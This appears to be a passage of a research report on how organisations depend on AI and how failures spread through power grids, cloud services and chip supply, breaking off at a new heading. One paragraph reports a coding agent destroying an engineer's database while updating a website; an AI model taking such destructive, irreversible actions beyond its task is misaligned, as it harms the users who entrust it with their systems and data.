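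The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. AI made their tasks take 19% longer. The developers believed it had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by an average of 40 percentage points. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

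| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, so the trial missed some of the largest gains. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

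These refusals are evidence of reliance on AI, but they don't show whether the developers were unable to work without it or merely unwilling. The difference matters in an outage, because a nurse who dislikes reading whole charts can still read them, but one who never learned to read them quickly cannot take over from the agent.

A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it did not measure the gain over working without AI.

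### How large the gain may be now

Estimates of the full gain in 2026 rest on weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported finishing tasks three times as fast with AI, but on three measures of the value of their work, the median gains were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less, such as building an interactive display of data that a research project hardly needs. On one value measure, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

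METR's survey sample was far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more measures. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the errors in earlier self-reports, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

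AI companies may rely on AI more than anyone else. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

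METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the benchmarks chosen. Outsiders cannot fully check this result, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

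These gains also give a rough measure of what an organisation could lose. If AI multiplies output by u, its sudden removal cuts output by

1 − 1/u

A 1.4-fold gain implies a loss of 29%, and a twofold gain implies a loss of 50%. The 50% loss equals the invented strength of the link from agents to organisations in the weaker ring described earlier. The true loss would be smaller if staff could switch to another AI model and larger if they had lost skills.

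The length of the outage matters too. If output halves during a two-hour outage in a 40-hour week, the organisation loses one hour's work, or 2.5% of the week's output, and may make it up later.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks and gave economists a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. They compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, with users in nearby countries over the same dates. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a shared holiday.

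*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that software releases by Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. A release is a finished version of a program that others can download. Only 2.4% of these developers published one on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, so some developers may have spent those two days restoring their access.

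*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study by the same economists, replaced this paper. It covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after. The overall output of experienced developers did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some output on each of the first two business days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. ChatGPT's wrong answers had probably been slowing them down. The earlier paper's headline figure of 50% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much organisations depended on AI in 2023.

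*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found a modest loss of output. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4%. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. When access returned, reviews, discussions and reports of problems increased by 9.6%.

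The two studies' results differ for beginners, who gained most from ChatGPT in this study. Both results could be right if beginners do better at first without misleading answers but later get stuck on problems they cannot solve alone. Bonabi and colleagues' study is the better guide to the effects of losing access for weeks, because designing, writing and testing software takes longer than the four days in the shorter study.

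In this natural experiment, output held up well when people lost one new tool and had substitutes. Neither study shows what such a ban would do now. ChatGPT was then five months old, so few organisations had reorganised their work around it. Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and the ban did not cover newly launched rivals such as Claude.

The ban also had effects outside software. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Because the comparison holds the company constant, it is good evidence that the analysts in Italy had been using ChatGPT in their work.

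### Outages as natural experiments

Outages come without warning and usually end within hours, so they can show how quickly people stop work. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin, Cheng and Zhao at Singapore Management University on eight ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock market hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell by roughly 10%.

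The decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had published news that day, when there was more to interpret, and larger among professional investors than private ones. A separate study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He), found that private investors traded 5.6% less during outages.

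These are strong designs for establishing a link because the outages occurred at different times of day and were unrelated to the stocks. But a fall in trading does not necessarily harm anyone. Investors may place the same orders later, and some may be better off for not trading.

Anecdotes from later outages are much less reliable. When Claude failed on 24 February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90% (NDTV, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*). The founder also admitted to not having written a line of code in two months, which is more informative but concerns only one person.

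### Failures without an outage

An agent that keeps running can do more damage than one that stops. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent destroyed his database. Restoring the agent's service would not recover the lost data, so the organisation needs a copy that the agent cannot reach.

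A gradual decline in quality is harder to notice than an outage. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes how three engineering mistakes made Claude Code worse for seven weeks before Anthropic explained the problem. Many users assumed they were at fault. A status page that reports only whether a service is running would not have warned them.

Tech Newsday's *Developers report declining reliability in Anthropic's Claude Code tool* (2026) reports that staff at the chip company AMD analysed their own records of 6,852 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls (actions the agent takes in other software). They found that since February, Claude Code had more often stopped tasks early or shown other signs of incomplete reasoning. Stella Laurenzo, director of AMD's AI group, said her team no longer trusted it with highly complex work.

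The AMD case is an observed example of an agent's failure spreading to an organisation and reducing that organisation's demand for the agent. Demand for AI as a whole may not have fallen, since the team could have moved the work to a rival product. Not every customer would have reacted in the same way. A hospital that keeps no record of how often nurses correct its agents might keep paying for a worse service.

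Suppliers may be unable to warn their customers of risks even if they want to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study funded by Microsoft, describes a chain in which one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. A company may keep a known weakness secret or fail to notice a risk it has created, and some risks may arise only when the companies' products interact. The organisation using the model remains responsible to its regulator for harm it had little chance of foreseeing.

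Ahmed and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which users reject an accurate system after seeing it make one mistake. If nurses abandoned a useful alarm for this reason, the hospital would lose its benefit even though the technology had no continuing fault. Good integration would give nurses regular figures on the alarm's hits and misses, so that they would not judge it by a single error.

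### Skills and trained staff

Trained staff are the most general fallback, because they can work during an outage and recognise a bad answer. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills when machines do the work now has some direct support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

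The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This finding is worrying because it concerns experienced specialists and a result that matters to patients. However, the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or whether practice would reverse it. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and regularly test how doctors at those and other centres perform without it.

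In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied office work by asking ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Participants delayed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards. They often underestimated how long work would take, and one rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

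Several participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, and some got better help from colleagues than they had from AI. The study measured participants' experiences, not their output. The researchers had selected people who depended on AI, most of them students, but may have missed the most dependent. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

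The average worker in METR's survey had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. Most therefore learned to program before agents could do it for them. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at major technology companies say they have stopped writing code. Those engineers could probably still take over if the agents failed, but their successors may not be able to.

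A fallback plan that names "manual working" should therefore specify who can do the work, how fast they can do it and when they last practised. The hospital could switch off its discharge agent for one planned shift a month and count the discharges and errors. If staff took three times as long per discharge in December as in January, the fallback would have weakened even though the written plan had not changed. Practice takes time, which reduces the savings from AI, so managers under financial pressure have a reason to skip it.

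### Weak returns and the productivity J-curve

Surveys of whole economies show much less reliance on AI than surveys of programmers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Firms were chosen to represent their economies, so this is better evidence than a poll of a consultancy's clients, but the effects are still executives' estimates.

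One explanation is that AI cannot yet do much of the work reliably. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time, but someone must check and finish its work.

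*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a rival explanation, in which weak early returns are a sign of investment. In this theory, a technology with many uses yields benefits only after firms train staff, redesign procedures and organise their data. This work takes time immediately, but official statistics mostly fail to count the resulting know-how as an asset. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

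A hypothetical hospital has 100 staff and discharges 1,000 patients a month, or 10 per employee. It assigns 10 staff to redesign discharges around AI agents. The other 90 discharge 900 patients a month, so measured productivity across all 100 staff falls to 9 per employee. Once the redesign is complete, all 100 return to normal work and discharge 1,200 patients a month, or 12 per employee. A manager who judged the project during the redesign would see only the loss and might cancel the project.

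The J-curve is difficult to test during the dip, because poor returns fit both a worthwhile investment and a waste of money. The two explanations differ in what should happen next:

- Under the J-curve, firms that spend heavily on training and redesign should do worse than similar firms at first and better a few years later.
- If AI is simply not useful enough, those firms should fall behind and stay behind.
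- If use is shallow, most firms should spend little on redesign and see little change in either direction.

The survey of executives fits shallow use best, since most firms reported no effect rather than an early loss. But executives might not notice a small dip, and an average across whole economies could hide a minority of firms that are well along the curve.

Under the J-curve explanation, a firm that cancels its AI subscriptions during the dip gives up a later gain, and many such cancellations would reduce AI suppliers' revenue even though the technology worked. Firms would also become more dependent on AI as their returns grew, because the redesigned procedures that make AI profitable stop working without it. A firm would lose little from an outage early in the redesign and much more from one a few years later.

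### Deep dependence and shallow use

The evidence supports rising dependence on AI, which is deepest in software development and at AI companies. Developers there turn down paid work that excludes AI, and the estimated gains imply that output could fall by a third or a half without it. Much of the wider economy has adopted AI without coming to rely on it. The evidence for deep dependence comes mostly from self-reports and people's choices, because the studies that measured a loss of access used data from 2023 and found small or brief effects.

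A compute failure would therefore harm a software company much more than a typical firm, whose staff still do most of the work themselves. Typical firms would thus limit how far the failure spreads. But they would also lose little by cancelling their AI services, so a price rise, a scandal or a disappointing year could reduce their demand, which makes AI providers' revenue less secure. A software company that had reorganised around agents would be more exposed to their failure, but it would probably keep paying after a bad outage, perhaps to a second provider as well.

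An organisation that uses little AI can still depend on it through its suppliers. A hospital may use few agents itself but buy its records software from a company whose developers rely on them. If those developers cannot find a fault without their coding agent, an AI outage that coincides with a fault in the records software will prolong the hospital's disruption, even though the hospital's own plans do not mention AI.

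## Incident records from power grids, clouds and chip supply

Grid operators and cloud companies often publish accounts of their failures, some timed to the second. How failures spread within compute supply is therefore better documented than any other part of a cascade, but the accounts rarely follow a failure as far as the organisations that use AI.

### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the largest collection of data centres in the world. Dominion Energy supplies their electricity, and PJM Interconnection operates the wider grid, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. On the morning of 22 July 2026, part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the sequence from PJM's and Dominion's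 preliminary findings:

1. *07:56:09.* The damaged line short-circuits. Protective equipment disconnects it within two or three cycles of the alternating current, about 33 to 50 milliseconds. It then reconnects the line in case the fault has gone, and disconnects it again.
2. *07:56:25 and 07:56:30.* The circuit breakers at the two ends of the line each try again and fail.
3. *07:56:33.* Data centres move 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid to their own backup supplies. Power stations are now producing more than customers use, so voltage and frequency rise. Frequency peaks at 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60.
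4. *07:57:25 and 07:57:30.* Each end makes a last attempt, and the line stays disconnected.
5. *07:57:40.* Data centres move another 1,099 MW to backup.
6. *By 07:59:55.* Dominion's automatic equipment and operators have disconnected capacitors, which raise voltage, and connected reactors, which lower it.

PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes the rules allow. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

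In McLaughlin's Reuters report that day, the head of Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors, said customers had described flickering lights and noises from refrigerators. The company estimates that the disturbance reached 100 million homes, with the sharpest effects lasting about two minutes.

Published figures for the lost demand range from 3 to 4 gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW), mainly because they measure different things:

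| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 3 GW | Reuters's figure on the day, from PJM's operating data |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across the whole PJM grid, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 3,928 MW | Peak of PJM's "area control error", a measure of the imbalance between supply and use |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two waves in Dominion's timeline |

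PJM's "approximately 3,800 MW" matches the fall across its grid, and its later "nearly 3.9 GW" matches the fall in Dominion's area. Its "nearly 4,000 MW" is a looser rounding. The sum of the waves may overstate the demand offline at any one moment, because some sites could have returned before others left. PJM's lowest reading came at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Either some demand had already returned by the second wave or the two sets of measurements do not match.

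### One cascade or two shared shocks

The first wave looks like a common-cause failure. A short circuit lowers the voltage for nearby customers, so many data centres experienced the same dip and their equipment reacted in the same way. PJM describes the second wave as propagation, in which the voltage rose because the first sites had disconnected, and the high voltage caused more sites to disconnect.

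The last two attempts to reconnect the line may instead have caused the second wave. They came 15 and 10 seconds before it, and each would have caused a new voltage dip. If so, the event was a pair of common-cause failures, with no cascade among data centres. Logs from the backup equipment would show whether each site disconnected because of low or high voltage.

Either way, the disturbance spread from the data centres to the grid, which had correctly disconnected one faulty line and could still supply its customers. The sites switched to backup power, which is meant to keep servers running. Nobody has shown that computing stopped, and none of these accounts mentions a failed AI service, so a hospital's AI agents could have kept working throughout.

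In August, PJM reported no significant effects on reliability, but in November, when it asked the federal regulator for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote of "serious threats" to the grid's reliability and safety. Both accounts can be true if the first describes what happened and the second describes what might have happened with a larger loss. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, so the 3.9 GW lost was more than a third of that demand. It forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the same share disconnected again, the loss could be about 15 GW, though a single line fault would be unlikely to affect sites all over PJM's territory.

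### How backup equipment counts disturbances

Engineers had warned of this kind of event. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on another of Dominion's lines, which Carrier Management (2025) identifies as the Ox-Possum line near Fairfax. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. A similar loss followed in February 2025.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. In its *Incident Review* of the 2024 incident, NERC reported six short circuits in 82 seconds, one from the original fault and five from attempts to reconnect the line. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, during which voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

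A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that takes over when grid voltage dips. NERC describes three patterns of response:

- A UPS with batteries carries the servers through the dip and returns them to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.
- A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while it starts a diesel engine. The site then stays on diesel, typically until staff switch it back by hand.
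- A counting scheme can sit on top of a battery system. After a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moves the site to backup and keeps it there until staff reconnect it.

When the third dip came in 2024, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection attempts and the counting schemes. NERC's 2025 presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* uses the nickname "3 strikes you're out" for this kind of scheme.

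| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Failed surge protector | Line pulled out of its sleeve |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of demand | Hours for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

Counting schemes may have acted again in 2026. The third short circuit would have come at 07:56:25, once more about 16 seconds after the first, and the first wave disconnected eight seconds later. PJM has said only that the cause was probably how the sites respond to voltage changes.

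Both automatic systems in the 2024 event worked as designed. Reconnecting a line restores power quickly if the cause of the fault, such as a fallen branch, is gone. Disconnecting from an unstable supply protects expensive servers. Together, the two systems turned a minor fault into a large loss of demand, which is close to what Perrow means by interactive complexity. NERC advises grid operators to consider sensitive customers when they set up reconnection. Longer gaps between attempts could keep the count below three in a minute, but customers on that line would wait longer for power.

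### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Grid operators already require it of many generators. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them.

In September 2026, PJM proposed requirements for how large computing sites respond to voltage dips, set out for its planning committee in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). A site could reduce its power use in proportion to the fall in voltage during a moderate dip, and as far as necessary during a deeper one. Cooling equipment could disconnect if voltage fell below 35% of normal. Within two seconds of voltage returning to between 90% and 110% of normal, the site would have to draw more than 90% of its earlier power.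 Batteries could therefore still protect the servers, but the site could not switch to diesel for half an hour because of a dip lasting a twentieth of a second.

The proposal would also require sites to keep drawing their previous level of power while grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. The July peak of 60.092 hertz was well inside that range, so voltage was the more pressing problem.

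Other operators and utilities have made different choices:

| Operator or utility | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| PJM (proposal) | Return to over 90% of earlier power within two seconds |
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | The same, with exemptions for many sites approved before 14 November 2025 |
| MISO, which operates a grid in the Midwest and South (draft) | Return to over 90% within one second, unless studies support a slower recovery |
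| Dominion | Survive at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each |
| American Electric Power, a utility in PJM | Survive at least two voltage disturbances in a row |

Dominion's requirement closely matches the sequence of dips in July 2024. American Electric Power's minimum would still let a site leave the grid at the third dip, as the counting schemes do. PJM's September slides specify the depth and duration of the dips a site must survive, but not how many in a row. That number matters as much as the recovery time, because a site that rides through two dips and leaves at the third would repeat the 2024 event.

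On 16 November, PJM filed its proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity. The proposal covers sites of 50 MW or more, and PJM requested a start date of 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year to comply, counted from the start date or from the beginning of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the sites had followed them. According to PJM (2026), FERC prompted the filing in June by objecting that PJM's terms of service contained no ride-through requirement.

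NERC is writing continent-wide rules in stages. Its first standards for large computing sites passed an industry ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM then submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. Wharton explains that NERC's first stage covers connection procedures and data for computer models of the grid, and leaves minimum ride-through requirements for 2027. A NERC draft paper suggests the Texas rule as a starting point, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Most of the sites that disconnected from the grid in July are still allowed to do so again until some of these rules take effect.

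### Power swings that damage data centres

Data centres can also damage their own equipment through swings in their power demand. When developers train an AI model, hundreds of thousands of chips may start and pause their calculations together, so power demand rises and falls within milliseconds. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, draws on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data-centre industries.

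Several sources described broken cranks in small gas engines at data centres. One said that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which then added batteries to smooth the swings in power demand. The head of GeoPura, a hydrogen company, reported cracked turbines at smaller British sites. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, some operators have had to replace batteries used for smoothing after months or even weeks.

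A person who works on financing data centres told Malik that some run only about 80% of the time. At 80%, a data centre would lose 73 days of operation a year. Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability of one planned campus in Texas, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The campus's developer has moved its first power delivery from 2027 to 2028, partly to allow time for the necessary engineering.

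The accounts describe the same plausible mechanism and identify specific parts that broke. But they give no failure rate, some of the most striking accounts are anonymous, and several of the people quoted sell equipment that smooths power. The 80% figure comes from one person and does not show how much of the lost time was due to power swings. Maintenance records from sites with and without smoothing equipment would be much stronger evidence. Operators can also smooth demand by running meaningless calculations on idle chips, which protects the equipment but wastes electricity.

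### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Cloud services can fail even when their power supply and hardware are working. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had such a failure at its northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time). Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes how the failure spread.

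1. *11:48 p.m.* Several copies of an automatic program maintain the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy is running late and replaces a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deletes the old set as out of date. DynamoDB's regional address is now blank, so other programs cannot find the database.
2. *2:25 a.m.* Engineers finish restoring the records by hand. Customers' programs can find the database again by 2:40.
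3. *From 2:25 a.m.* A different problem takes over. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps time-limited "leases" on its physical servers, and many of them expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. EC2's control system tries to renew them all. The queue is so long that renewals expire before they finish and join the queue again. Existing machines keep running, but customers cannot start new ones.
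4. *4:14 a.m.* Engineers begin to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the control system. It recovers its leases by 5:28.
5. *Morning.* New machines start before their network settings arrive. Automatic health checks misread the delay as a fault and repeatedly remove working capacity from the load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. Engineers turn off the automatic removal at 9:36.
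6. *2:09 p.m.* The load balancers return to normal, more than 14 hours after the first error.

The original fault lasted less than three hours, but its consequences continued for more than eleven hours afterwards. Each service failed because it needed something from the one before, and this propagation is clearly documented. The AI search company Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

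### Retry storms and metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures that continue after their original cause has gone. A trigger, such as a brief outage, pushes a busy system into overload. The overload then creates more work, which keeps the system overloaded. The system recovers only when someone substantially reduces its load or changes its behaviour.

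The most familiar example is a retry storm. Programs usually repeat a request that fails, which is sensible when the failure is isolated. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Its customers' programs try each request up to three times. If the service stops for ten seconds, every request fails and the traffic can rise to

800 × 3 = 2,400 attempts a second

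When the service returns, it faces more than twice the traffic it can handle. If it answers so slowly that most programs give up and retry, traffic stays near 2,400 requests a second, and the service is busy with requests that programs have already abandoned. This could not happen at a normal load below 333 requests a second, because three attempts at every request would still fit within the service's capacity. At a normal load between 333 and 1,000, the service works well on ordinary days but may not recover by itself from a short interruption.

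Retries also multiply when one program calls another. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, by the Amazon engineer Brooker, describes a request that passes through five layers of software. If each layer makes three attempts, one customer's request can become 3⁵, or 243, requests to the database at the bottom. Agent systems may add layers, since an agent, its orchestration software and the program that connects it to the model could each retry.

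The EC2 failure fits the definition of a metastable failure. The missing address triggered it, and the expired renewals kept the control system overloaded after the address was restored. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse". *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures in public reports from 11 organisations, and attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to this mechanism.

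The remedies cost little compared with spare data centres. Programs can wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that they do not all retry at once, and stop after a fixed number of retries. A provider can reject excess requests immediately, which lets it finish the ones it accepts. With these measures, individual requests recover slightly more slowly, and a provider cannot force every customer to adopt them.

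### When several AI services fail together

A retry storm could explain why one AI service fails soon after another, but nobody has shown that one linked the failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026. None of the three companies identified a shared cause in its explanation. OpenAI's second period of errors is equally consistent with traffic returning too fast after the first repair and with that repair being incomplete.

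An earlier case did have a shared cause. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Prince (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and software that handled customers' traffic crashed. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours. Because the fault lay between the users and the AI companies, anyone whose only route to a model went through Cloudflare could not reach it, even if the model was working.

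This matters for any organisation that keeps a second provider as a fallback. In an invented example, a hospital has contracts with two model providers, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about 7.3 hours a month. The hospital's time without any model depends on how many of those failures are shared:

| Share of each provider's downtime with a common cause | Time a month with both down |
|---|---|
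| None | About 4 minutes |
| 10% | About 47 minutes |
| 50% | About 3.7 hours |
| All | 7.3 hours |

Even if the two providers share a tenth of their downtime, the second contract removes nearly 90% of the time the hospital would be without a model. Common causes account for almost all of the remaining downtime, so a third provider with the same weakness would reduce it only slightly. The hospital would do better to ask its two providers which clouds and traffic carriers they use, and to choose a pair with few in common.

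The calculation assumes that the second provider can take the work. That provider may be short of capacity when thousands of other customers switch at once, as in the example of the three providers with 20% to spare. The hospital's agents may also behave differently with another model, because their developers wrote and tested the instructions for the first one. Sending a small share of ordinary work to the second provider every day would reveal such problems early and keep the accounts and permissions working. Neither contract would help much if both models gave the same wrong answer.

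### Few makers of chips, memory and lithography machines

Chip supply is even more concentrated than cloud services. An advanced AI chip passes through several stages of manufacture, and at each one the buyer has very few choices:

- *Lithography.* The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells the machines.
- *Manufacturing.* TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, the leading designer. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated TSMC's share of all contract chip-making revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025.
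- *Memory.* AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

These stages come one after another, so a surplus at one cannot make up for a shortage at the next. Processors and memory, for example, are useless without each other.

The recorded shocks have been much milder than this concentration might suggest. On 3 April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, and TSMC reported that more than 70% of its chip-making tools had recovered within ten hours. This is good evidence of preparation for earthquakes, which are common in Taiwan. We can infer little from it about a blockade or a war, which could stop shipments for months and for which there is no comparable record.

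Governments have also interrupted supply deliberately. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. It recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed because the intended customers could not buy the chips.

A halt in new supply differs from a loss of installed capacity because chips already in data centres keep working. Suppose a provider has 100 units of compute and normally adds five a month and retires one, so it expects to have 124 after six months. If deliveries stop, it will have 94. Its current customers would hardly notice a 6% decline spread over half a year. But if customers' needs had grown as planned, the provider could meet only 76% of them.

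A data-centre failure that removed 20 of the 100 units would cut capacity immediately, but might last only hours. Stored spare parts, longer use of old chips and more efficient software could soften a halt in deliveries, whereas operators facing a sudden loss can use only what is already in place. The power swings that Malik describes count as losses of installed capacity. A site that runs 80% of the time loses a fifth of its potential output even if every chip arrived on schedule.

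Law can also take away access to chips that are installed and working. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Losing access would affect these customers much like losing a data centre, though the same machines could still serve others.

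## A case report: the United States outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November 2026, failures disrupted email, air travel, banking, payments and a classified government network in the United States. Officials found no sign of an attack. Some suggested that AI had contributed, because AI models were finding security flaws so fast that organisations broke their own systems in the rush to fix them. Unlike disruption from an AI outage or a wrong answer, this kind can occur without any AI system failing.

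### Six days of failures

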